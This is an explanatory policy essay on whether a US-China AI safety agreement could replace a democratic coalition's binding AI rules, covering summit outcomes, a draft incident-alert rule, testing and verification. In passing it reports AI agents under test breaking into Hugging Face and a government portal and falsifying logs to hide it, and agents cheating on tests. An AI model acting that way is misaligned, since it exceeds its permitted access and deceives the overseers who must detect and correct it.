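# Whether a US-China AI safety agreement can substitute for a democratic coalition's binding AI rules

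## The two proposals, and what it would mean for one to replace the other

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of 4 December 2026, two proposals for making these models safer compete for governments' attention. The first is an agreement between Washington and Beijing on how to handle the risks. The second is a set of common, legally binding rules written by a group of democracies, which would make access to their markets depend on compliance. Both require diplomatic effort, and a government that expects the first to work has a reason to put off the second.

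The pact is a bilateral US-China agreement on AI risk, and a limited version exists. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident, and on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the wording of the White House fact sheet. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A fuller pact would add shared tests for dangerous capabilities, common standards or outright limits. Shlomit Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues for shared warning signs and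 enforceable brakes. She thinks the two governments could have both without trusting each other, so long as each is confident enough that the other also faces constraints.

The coalition is a group of democracies that apply common binding AI rules, meaning legal duties with penalties for breach. The best-known blueprint comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that a qualified third party should test every model above a threshold of computing power, and that the government should have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. In the international half of the plan, which Jordan Ryan summarises and criticises in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), democracies would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted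 partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Anthropic has interests both for and against the plan, since testing duties would cost it money and chip restrictions would hurt its Chinese competitors.

Neither idea was new in 2026, but the choice between them became urgent as the dangers became concrete while the American president resisted regulation at home and opened talks with Beijing. Amodei identifies the turning point as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much harm frontier models could do to cybersecurity. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) cites the break-in as one reason for urgency. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported a letter from AI company staff who wanted tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same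 rules at the same time. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that by September, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit agenda. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and other governments have to decide how much of their own rule-making should wait for the result.

### Two coalitions with one name

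The phrase "coalition of democracies" covers two different groups, which would have very different power over developers.

In one version, Amodei's, the United States leads the coalition. The great advantage of this version is that an American statute directly reaches OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all American companies. The nearest existing body is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. In November the United States and nine partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed its San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA, the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and will protect the ports, power supplies and networks on which the supply chain relies. Neither of these two areas of work includes testing models. Qatar and the Emirates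 are not democracies, and the declaration is not binding. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, contrasts it on this last point with NATO's mutual-defence treaty.

The other coalition would consist of middle powers acting without Washington. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough economic or diplomatic weight to shape rules jointly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some real technological choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help bring them together. On 21 September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", endorsed by 22 political leaders. They ask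 companies for mandatory pre-deployment tests (evaluations for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a model's release) and ask governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also want United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of endorsers, and that the Call is not binding regulation.

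France then led its own declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which both companies and governments could sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Neither group is strictly a club of democracies. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists leaders from Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates among the endorsers of the September Call. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of an essay from Australia's Lowy Institute, identifies unsettled membership as the coalition's greatest weakness, because there is no agreement on whether Turkey or India would count, and the fight over admission may come before the coalition does. Australia,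 Singapore and the Emirates are on both the San Francisco and September lists. The European Union comes closest to a working coalition, since its AI Act already applies common binding rules to companies across 27 member states.

Whether a US-China pact can replace a coalition's rules depends partly on whether the United States belongs to the coalition. If it does, one American statute on frontier developers could implement both. If it doesn't, the members have direct jurisdiction over only a few developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and must influence the rest by making sales, supplies or contracts depend on compliance. A coalition without the United States would serve partly to protect its members from American policy decisions, including a deal with China.

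### What "binding" can mean

Governments use the word "binding" for commitments of very different strength. It also helps to ask whom each commitment binds, because an agreement that binds two states may impose no obligations on the companies in them.

| Form | Who owes the duty | What a breach costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Legal claims and countermeasures by the other parties | Chemical Weapons Convention |
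| Executive agreement | The states, on the signature of their governments | The same | The 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline |
| Trade agreement | The states that join it | Loss of trade benefits | Singapore-Australia digital economy agreement |
| Joint political statement | Nobody, in law | Embarrassment | San Francisco Declaration; the Paris call |
| Statute with fines | Companies | Fines and court orders | The EU's AI Act; California's SB 53 |

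US law distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, but international law treats both as obligations of the state. A treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while a president can conclude an executive agreement on his own authority or under an existing statute. Treaties are more formal but not always more durable. For example, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

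Trade agreements deserve more attention than they usually get in this debate. The Lowy essay, as Huxiu summarizes it, treats them as the main way to give AI rules legal force, because a state that breaks an AI clause loses trade advantages it already has. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is following this model by writing AI governance terms into its Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The duty still falls on the state, but the penalty is an economic loss imposed from outside.

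Trump and Xi have so far produced at most a joint political statement, the only form in the table that puts nobody under a legal duty. Their September result is a pair of announcements. In November, after their meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed on human control over military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained it. Bessent himself described the agreement in two different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without one. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not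 the second, and there is no text to settle which one the leaders made.

### How a promise between states reaches a company

Suppose the US and Chinese governments agree that no developer in either country may release a frontier model until an independent tester has checked whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Several things have to happen before that promise changes what a company does.

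1. The two governments sign. The obligation falls on the two states. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou owes nobody a test yet.
2. Each state turns the promise into national law, a step known as domestic implementation. In the United States, Congress passes a statute or an agency uses a power it already has; in China, the legislature or a ministry issues the rule. Somebody has to define which models count, what the test consists of and who may run it.
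3. Each state gives an agency the staff, the access to models and the authority to stop a release.
4. The developer submits its model. The agency clears it or blocks it, and fines a developer that skips the test.
5. Each government can now report truthfully that it is keeping its word, and the other can try to find out whether the report is true.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban private parties from doing anything the treaty bans the state from doing. The United States ratified it in 1997 and passed a law to implement it in 1998.

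If the second step fails in one country, companies in the other carry a burden that their foreign rivals escape, and they will lobby their government to leave the pact. A pact on company conduct therefore requires binding rules on companies in both countries. At most, it could replace the rules of countries outside the pact.

Washington has some ways to restrict an AI company without a new statute. Fortune reported that earlier in 2026, Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, so national law can evidently halt a frontier model. But export controls are meant to govern what foreigners may receive, and Fortune described the administration's restrictions and selective releases in that period as having few rules and little transparency. Using such controls to enforce a pact would therefore give the other party little to rely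 on. A new federal statute is unlikely while Trump holds that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA quoted him.

Governments can keep some promises without passing laws that bind companies. A president can order his generals to keep a human in command of a strike, and an official can phone a counterpart. The incident channel is only partly a promise of this kind, because a government can't warn of an accident in a private laboratory unless it knows about it, and that generally depends on the developer reporting it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency office. Amodei also includes prompt incident reporting in his list of duties for a federal law. Until both countries impose such a duty, their governments can share only what companies choose to tell them and what their intelligence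 services find.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Two arrangements that seem to have nothing in common, such as a telephone line and a statute with fines, can be compared by asking the same questions about both.

The November understanding covers two armed forces, but not a company that lets an AI agent loose on the internet. SB 53 places duties on developers but none on the Pentagon. Rules that apply at the moment of sale can easily miss two kinds of conduct. The first is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test, so a rule about release alone would not have applied to them. The second is what strangers do with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A law can bind the developer up to the day of publication, but after that regulators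 have to find each user.

The two proposals cover different risks. Amodei wants tests for four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The incident channel addresses the risk that one government mistakes an AI accident for an attack and retaliates. A pact can reduce that risk and do nothing about biological weapons, so whether it can replace binding rules has to be judged separately for each risk.

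Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. The checking may be done by the developer itself, a private evaluator, a national agency, the other state or an international body. The September Call asks for qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Nobody checks the November understanding, and it is hard to see how an American inspector would establish that a Chinese officer, and not a program, approved a strike. Ryan argues that the coalition has a verification problem too, because verification requires visibility where the risks are, and a closed group of friendly states cannot see into a rival's laboratories.

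The two proposals differ in how they punish a breach. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is significant even for a frontier developer. When one great power breaks an agreement with another, the usual sanction is that the injured party stops complying too, which punishes the offender but removes the protection for everybody else. Voluntary texts have no sanction. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

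*Does it outlast a change of leader or mood?* In Shenzhen Trump assured Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office. Domestic rules can be just as short-lived if they rest on an executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A statute lasts longer because its opponents need a majority to repeal it, and no president can repeal a state law by executive order. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes recent reports of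 AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning shot.

For any given risk, the weakest of the five answers limits how much protection an arrangement can give, so the answers cannot be added up into a score. An arrangement that covers every risk and lasts for decades achieves nothing if it binds nobody, and good inspectors cannot make up for a lack of consequences when a party breaks the rules.

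### Full substitution, partial substitution and complementarity

The pact substitutes for the coalition on a given risk if the pact alone would give answers to the test's five questions at least as good as the coalition alone would. Substitution is full if this holds for every risk the coalition's rules would cover, and partial if it holds for only some of them. The two are complements on a risk if having both gives better answers than having either alone. The pact can therefore substitute for the coalition on some risks and complement it on others.

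The case for full substitution is that nearly all frontier developers are under American or Chinese jurisdiction, so two national laws could cover almost the whole industry before a dangerous model leaves its developer. Two parties also negotiate more easily than twenty. A coalition of democracies, even one that includes the United States, leaves out the country with the second most advanced developers. Amodei conceded this in a later essay, from September, writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The argument is strong for a fully implemented pact, but such a pact requires both countries to complete the second and third steps above, and as of December 2026 neither has promised the other to begin them.

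One argument against full substitution is that a US-China pact leaves out every other country. A frontier model built in California can harm a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Toronto, but the pact gives the Kenyan and Canadian governments no say in what counts as safe enough and their citizens no remedy. If one party breaks the pact, only the other has standing to complain, and it may prefer to drop the complaint in exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips. The Tribune counts 191 United Nations members outside the US-China dialogue and fears that talks on strategic stability could grow into an effort to set rules for all of them. A coalition's statute at least gives people in member states a regulator answerable to a parliament they elected. Ryan objects to the coalition on the grounds that those who must comply with rules should have some part in shaping them. That objection does count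 against a group of rich democracies, but it counts more against a pact between two countries.

The case for partial substitution is strongest in military relations between the two countries. Only their governments can ease fears that an American or Chinese commander will act on a machine's bad advice, or that one side will mistake a runaway program for a deliberate attack. A Canadian fine would not address either fear. Even a modest exchange between the two governments may have some value. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible but that the two leaders "just need to create political space" by acknowledging the risks to both countries.

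The two proposals could complement each other. A US-China pact on company conduct would need domestic laws to bind companies, and democracies that had already written definitions, built test laboratories and trained inspectors would have most of what the American side requires. The coalition, in turn, needs someone to bring in China. But the two can also obstruct each other, especially if the coalition is the American-led one and restricts chips as well as setting safety rules. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. The ministry had already responded to Amodei's September essay by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation. So far, this friction has not forced other states to choose sides. Australia agreed to a bilateral dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance within days of signing the declaration,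 according to The Standard.

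## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what a fuller pact would contain

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024. Both have since published three short commitments: humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials will discuss AI's risks and benefits, and the two countries will set up the incident channel. The rest of what people call the pact, including the promise about humans in military decisions, comes from statements American officials made before or after meetings.

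### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open the talks, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its country's technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session.

The two leaders got further six months later in Lima, where on 16 November 2024 they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a program that wrongly reported incoming missiles to the people making that decision would not breach it.

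Official talks then lapsed until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, noted that the White House had not confirmed this, although Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi discussed AI. Beijing was evidently keener to announce talks. According to Asia Times (2026), however, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July.

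Reuters described the planned September session as the first official one devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), but the session also covered trade. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that qualified as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that Greer kept chip controls off the agenda. The Chinese readout called the exchanges candid and constructive but did not mention the proposal.

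Beijing accepted the idea within the week. After Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, each government published its own list of results, and the two lists nearly match on AI. The Chinese list, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both the dialogue and the incident channel. Neither side explained how the channel would work. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

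Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected each country to share with the other the methods it had found to work best for testing advanced models ahead of release, and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of the speech, also includes his warning against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The speech is the only public sign that the dialogue might cover model testing, and it expresses one government's expectation.

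Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

It is doubtful whether the exchange that both governments had scheduled for November took place as a separate session. The Korea Times took the American wording to mean the leaders' own meeting, while VOA expected a round of talks around or during the summit. Beijing hosted a "US-China Political Dialogue" on 12 November, but party officials, businesspeople and scholars met there to discuss relations in general, and News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) does not mention AI. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and also covered trade and Taiwan. Neither government's accounts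 of Shenzhen mention AI experts meeting on the side. If the leaders' meeting was the exchange, it left little time for risk assessments or test methods.

### Where the two accounts differ

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, supports much less than the American officials claimed.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
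|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Tests before release | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | No mention |
| Human control | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans take part in military decisions | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
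| Guardrails | Trump: the two countries will set them up jointly | No mention |

Xi's sentence on human control is broader than Bessent's, since it covers all AI, not only armed forces. But Xi was saying what the two countries should do. Xinhua's account of the meeting uses the word "agreed" only once, for a plan to map out the future of the relationship in general. If an American commander accused China of breaking a promise on military AI, Beijing could truthfully answer that it had never published such a promise.

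The omission may reflect Beijing's preference for leaving military matters to the armed forces rather than a refusal by Xi. The armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a clause on human control would fit naturally in it. Still, the leaders could produce a written text when they wanted one. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military AI pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

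The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima was narrower, and both governments wrote it down. The only source for the newer promise is a television interview, though that promise would cover far more, perhaps every military decision in which AI plays a part.

### What Trump has said about international rules

On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He put the American lead at a year or more. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that two days earlier Xi had urged him to let the two countries draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

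As soon as the White House announced the new dialogue, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the administration had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

By 20 November, Trump was saying of super intelligence that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Technology outages were spreading in the United States at the time and had already led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for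 safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These positions are more consistent than they seem. Trump objects to rules made by a body in which the United States is one member among many, and to anything that would make America lose its lead. Neither objection applies to a modest deal between two presidents. He could therefore accept some version of the pact while rejecting the coalition's rules, even if both required the same tests of the same models. Required testing would also cost far less than trillions of dollars, though a limit on building larger models might not.

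### An incident channel and its alert rule

A fuller pact could contain five things, from easiest to hardest to agree on: a working incident channel, shared test methods, mutual recognition of test results, common prohibitions, and limits on development. Each step requires the two governments to reveal more to each other.

The channel is the easiest measure because each side can lower the risk of mistaken retaliation without giving up anything it is building. However, each side must admit its own companies' failures, and its notices will show the other side how well it monitors those companies.

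The two governments have published no rules for the channel, but the specialists whom VOA interviewed suggested several elements. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted word to reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Put together, with deadlines added, their suggestions might yield a rule like this:

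1. *Trigger.* Each party shall notify the other when it learns that an AI system developed or operated under its jurisdiction has entered or disrupted computer systems in either country without authorisation, and that this has caused or could cause serious physical or economic harm.
2. *Deadline.* The party shall send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller account within seven days.
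3. *Contents.* The notice shall state when the incident began, which systems it has affected, whether it is continuing and what the party is doing to stop it. The party need not disclose model parameters or source code.
4. *Recipient.* The notice shall go to a technical office that the other party staffs day and night. If the incident may affect nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, the party shall also inform the other's head of state at once.

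The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that these four clauses leave much unsettled. Because the trigger covers incidents "in either country", Washington would have had to tell Beijing that agents from OpenAI, an American company, had broken into Hugging Face, another American company. American negotiators would probably ask for "in the other country" instead. But notice would then be due only after the incident had crossed the border, leaving less time to prevent a misunderstanding. Neither wording would cover the Australian government health portal that, according to Australian authorities, an OpenAI agent breached.

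The word "learns" is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A 24-hour deadline would have started more than a week after the break-in began, and even later if it started only when the government found out. Unless both countries require major AI companies to report serious incidents, which Triolo considers a first step, a government could avoid having to report an incident by not finding out about it.

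The phrase "without authorisation" is ambiguous when applied to espionage. When a spy agency sends an AI agent into a foreign network, its own government has authorised the intrusion but the victim hasn't. If the rule covers only accidents, a government that detects an intrusion and receives no notice may conclude that the attack was deliberate, which is the misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent. A government whose spies have been careless also has a reason to report the operation as an accident. The negotiators could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating that a lack of notice proves nothing, but that would make the channel less reassuring.

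The phrase "developed or operated under its jurisdiction" is hard to apply to open-weight models. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank. The rule applies to China because a developer in Hangzhou built the model, but the developer and the Chinese government may both be unaware of the attack. The contents clause also has a gap. The recipient most needs an explanation of how the agent got in, but that explanation may describe a flaw that the recipient could exploit elsewhere. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

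### Shared tests and recognised results

Bessent's speech suggested that the two countries might share test methods. Officials would have to list dangerous capabilities and write a protocol for each that sets the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and the score that counts as dangerous. They would also have to decide whether testers switch off the developer's safeguards. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack with its safeguards on may carry one out with them off, so two laboratories could run the same tasks and reach opposite conclusions.

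Each side could share its protocols while keeping the tasks secret. Secrecy matters because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one, and because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which research could be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities or secrets, and considers shared protocols one of the more suitable areas.

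The gains would be uneven. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, so American testers can examine them without permission, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models, so they would have more to learn from a description of how Americans test them. The United States would gain some influence over the tests Chinese developers run before they publish a model's parameters.

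Mutual recognition goes further, because each regulator would accept the other country's results instead of repeating the test. The two countries' aviation authorities already do this to some extent with aircraft and parts. An AI version would need rules for accrediting laboratories, a limit on how much a developer may change a model before its certificate lapses, and a right to retest or to suspend recognition. An American regulator would want to see the records behind a Chinese certificate before relying on it, and those records would show what the model can do and where its defences fail. Recognition is usually worthwhile because it makes trade cheaper, but that benefit would be small here, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Its main value would be as evidence that the other side is running the tests, which the two governments might find less intrusive ways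 to get.

### Prohibitions and limits

In a common prohibition, both countries agree not to do or allow something. The two governments could extend the Lima commitment to other military decisions, forbid AI attacks on hospitals and power grids in peacetime, or ban the release of any model that gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon. The drafting would be difficult even where they agree on the aim. For example, Bessent's formula for major military operations needs a definition of human involvement that settles whether an officer who spends ten seconds approving a program's list of targets counts as involved.

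Governments reveal little by signing a prohibition, but the exceptions they request would be informative. A navy that asked to exempt missile defence, for example, would show how far it had automated that defence. Each government would benefit from fearing the other's machines less, but that depends on believing that the other is complying.

Limits on development would be the hardest part of a fuller pact. The two governments might cap the computing power a developer may use to train a single model, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. They would have to agree on a unit of measurement, on what counts as one training run, and on when the cap may rise. Each would also have to declare data centres, chips and training plans, which would reveal commercial secrets and military potential. In exchange, developers in both countries would get time to solve safety problems without fear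 that a rival would use the delay to overtake them.

But no cap would treat the two countries equally. A cap set today at the level of the best American models would let China keep working until it caught up, and the United States would lose the lead that Trump boasts of. A cap that stopped both countries where they are now would preserve that lead, but China would have little reason to accept permanent second place.

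### What Chinese law already requires

China would start implementing a pact at home with more law already in place than the US federal government has, although most of it serves a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, keep prohibited content out of the output and label AI-generated images and video. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can demand explanations of the training data and algorithms, and impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

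Chinese developers have thus faced compulsory checks for longer than European ones. The technical guidance for these assessments, issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks. Testers should put at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank to the model, which must answer at least 90 percent of them acceptably. The risks mainly concern content: subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights and inaccurate answers. The guidance mentions models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but only as long-term risks that deserve attention. An American official who accepted a Chinese certificate under these rules would therefore learn very little about whether the model can attack a power grid, because the tests mostly cover what it says, including about the Communist Party.

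The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment or tests of agents in a company's own laboratory. Since November 2025, China's cybersecurity rules have required ordinary network operators to report a serious incident within four hours and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. But that duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, and it does not clearly apply to a developer whose agent has damaged someone else's network. For the sample alert rule to work, Beijing would have to require such developers to report as well.

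China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the Chinese document closest to the American debate about catastrophic risk, has no legal force. Now in its third version, it offers guidance to developers and users and sets no penalties. A technical committee on cybersecurity standards issued the original in September 2024. The second version, a year later, gave more attention to the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to the loss of human control. Chinese regulators have turned guidance into binding measures before, and ministries can issue such measures without a parliamentary vote. Beijing could therefore put a promise into law, or repeal it, faster than Washington could.

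### How much the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the risks named and the governance methods proposed in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages and coded them with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency and reliability of AI systems and support for using AI to improve safety.

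The study is good evidence that American and Chinese negotiators could agree on an agenda, but weaker evidence that they could agree on rules. Two documents can both call for "reliable" systems but use the word differently, one for a chatbot that stays within the party line and the other for an agent that stays inside its test environment. The documents in the study also predate Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. Those events probably strengthened the shared concern about cyberattacks, but they also made AI's value as a weapon clearer to each government.

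### Whether more is possible

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the September summit achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. In remarks that VOA reported, he argued that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that there is little room for cooperation when both sides think they can win. Events since September mostly support him. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which produced no published text on AI.

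McGuire sees some use in the dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks and build confidence in the other. Sisson is more hopeful, arguing that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability outlast the warmth between two leaders. His argument depends on those contacts taking place, so the missing November session matters.

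Each government also suspects the other of wanting to use safety talks to win the race. Trump says that China wants to stop American progress. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appeared to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Both suspicions are reasonable, and they matter most for limits on development, because the level of a cap decides who gains. They matter much less for an alert about a runaway agent or a rule against helping terrorists make a pathogen. Neither country loses ground in the race when the other's hospitals stay open. When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could restrict military AI and still win, he made a similar distinction, saying that keeping humans involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

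His distinction holds less well for pre-release tests, which slow a developer down. A pact could require the same delay in both countries, but each government would have to believe that the other's developers were complying.

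## How each side could check that the other complies

David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, thinks Chinese promises about AI are worthless because nobody could check them. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). On the Chinese side, an account linked to state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after Washington had shown that its safety rules worked on American companies.

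*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) takes the opposite view, that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Which view is right depends on what each side promises. An inspector might be able to establish that a particular model took a particular test in March, but nobody can inspect "safe AI". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

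In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) sorted possible agreements by how well states could verify them. They judged that two states could already verify an exchange of knowledge about AI risks, within political limits. States could not verify rules on what data centres compute in 2025, but could become able to after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, so compliance with the November understanding on military AI would probably be hard to check.

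### Incidents, tests and withheld models

Each country could partly check the other's promise to report incidents, because a country harmed by an incident holds some of the evidence. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American port, American investigators could compare the port's records with Beijing's notice, or see that no notice had come. But if an agent got out of control inside a laboratory in Hangzhou and harmed nobody abroad, Washington would have no records of its own to check.

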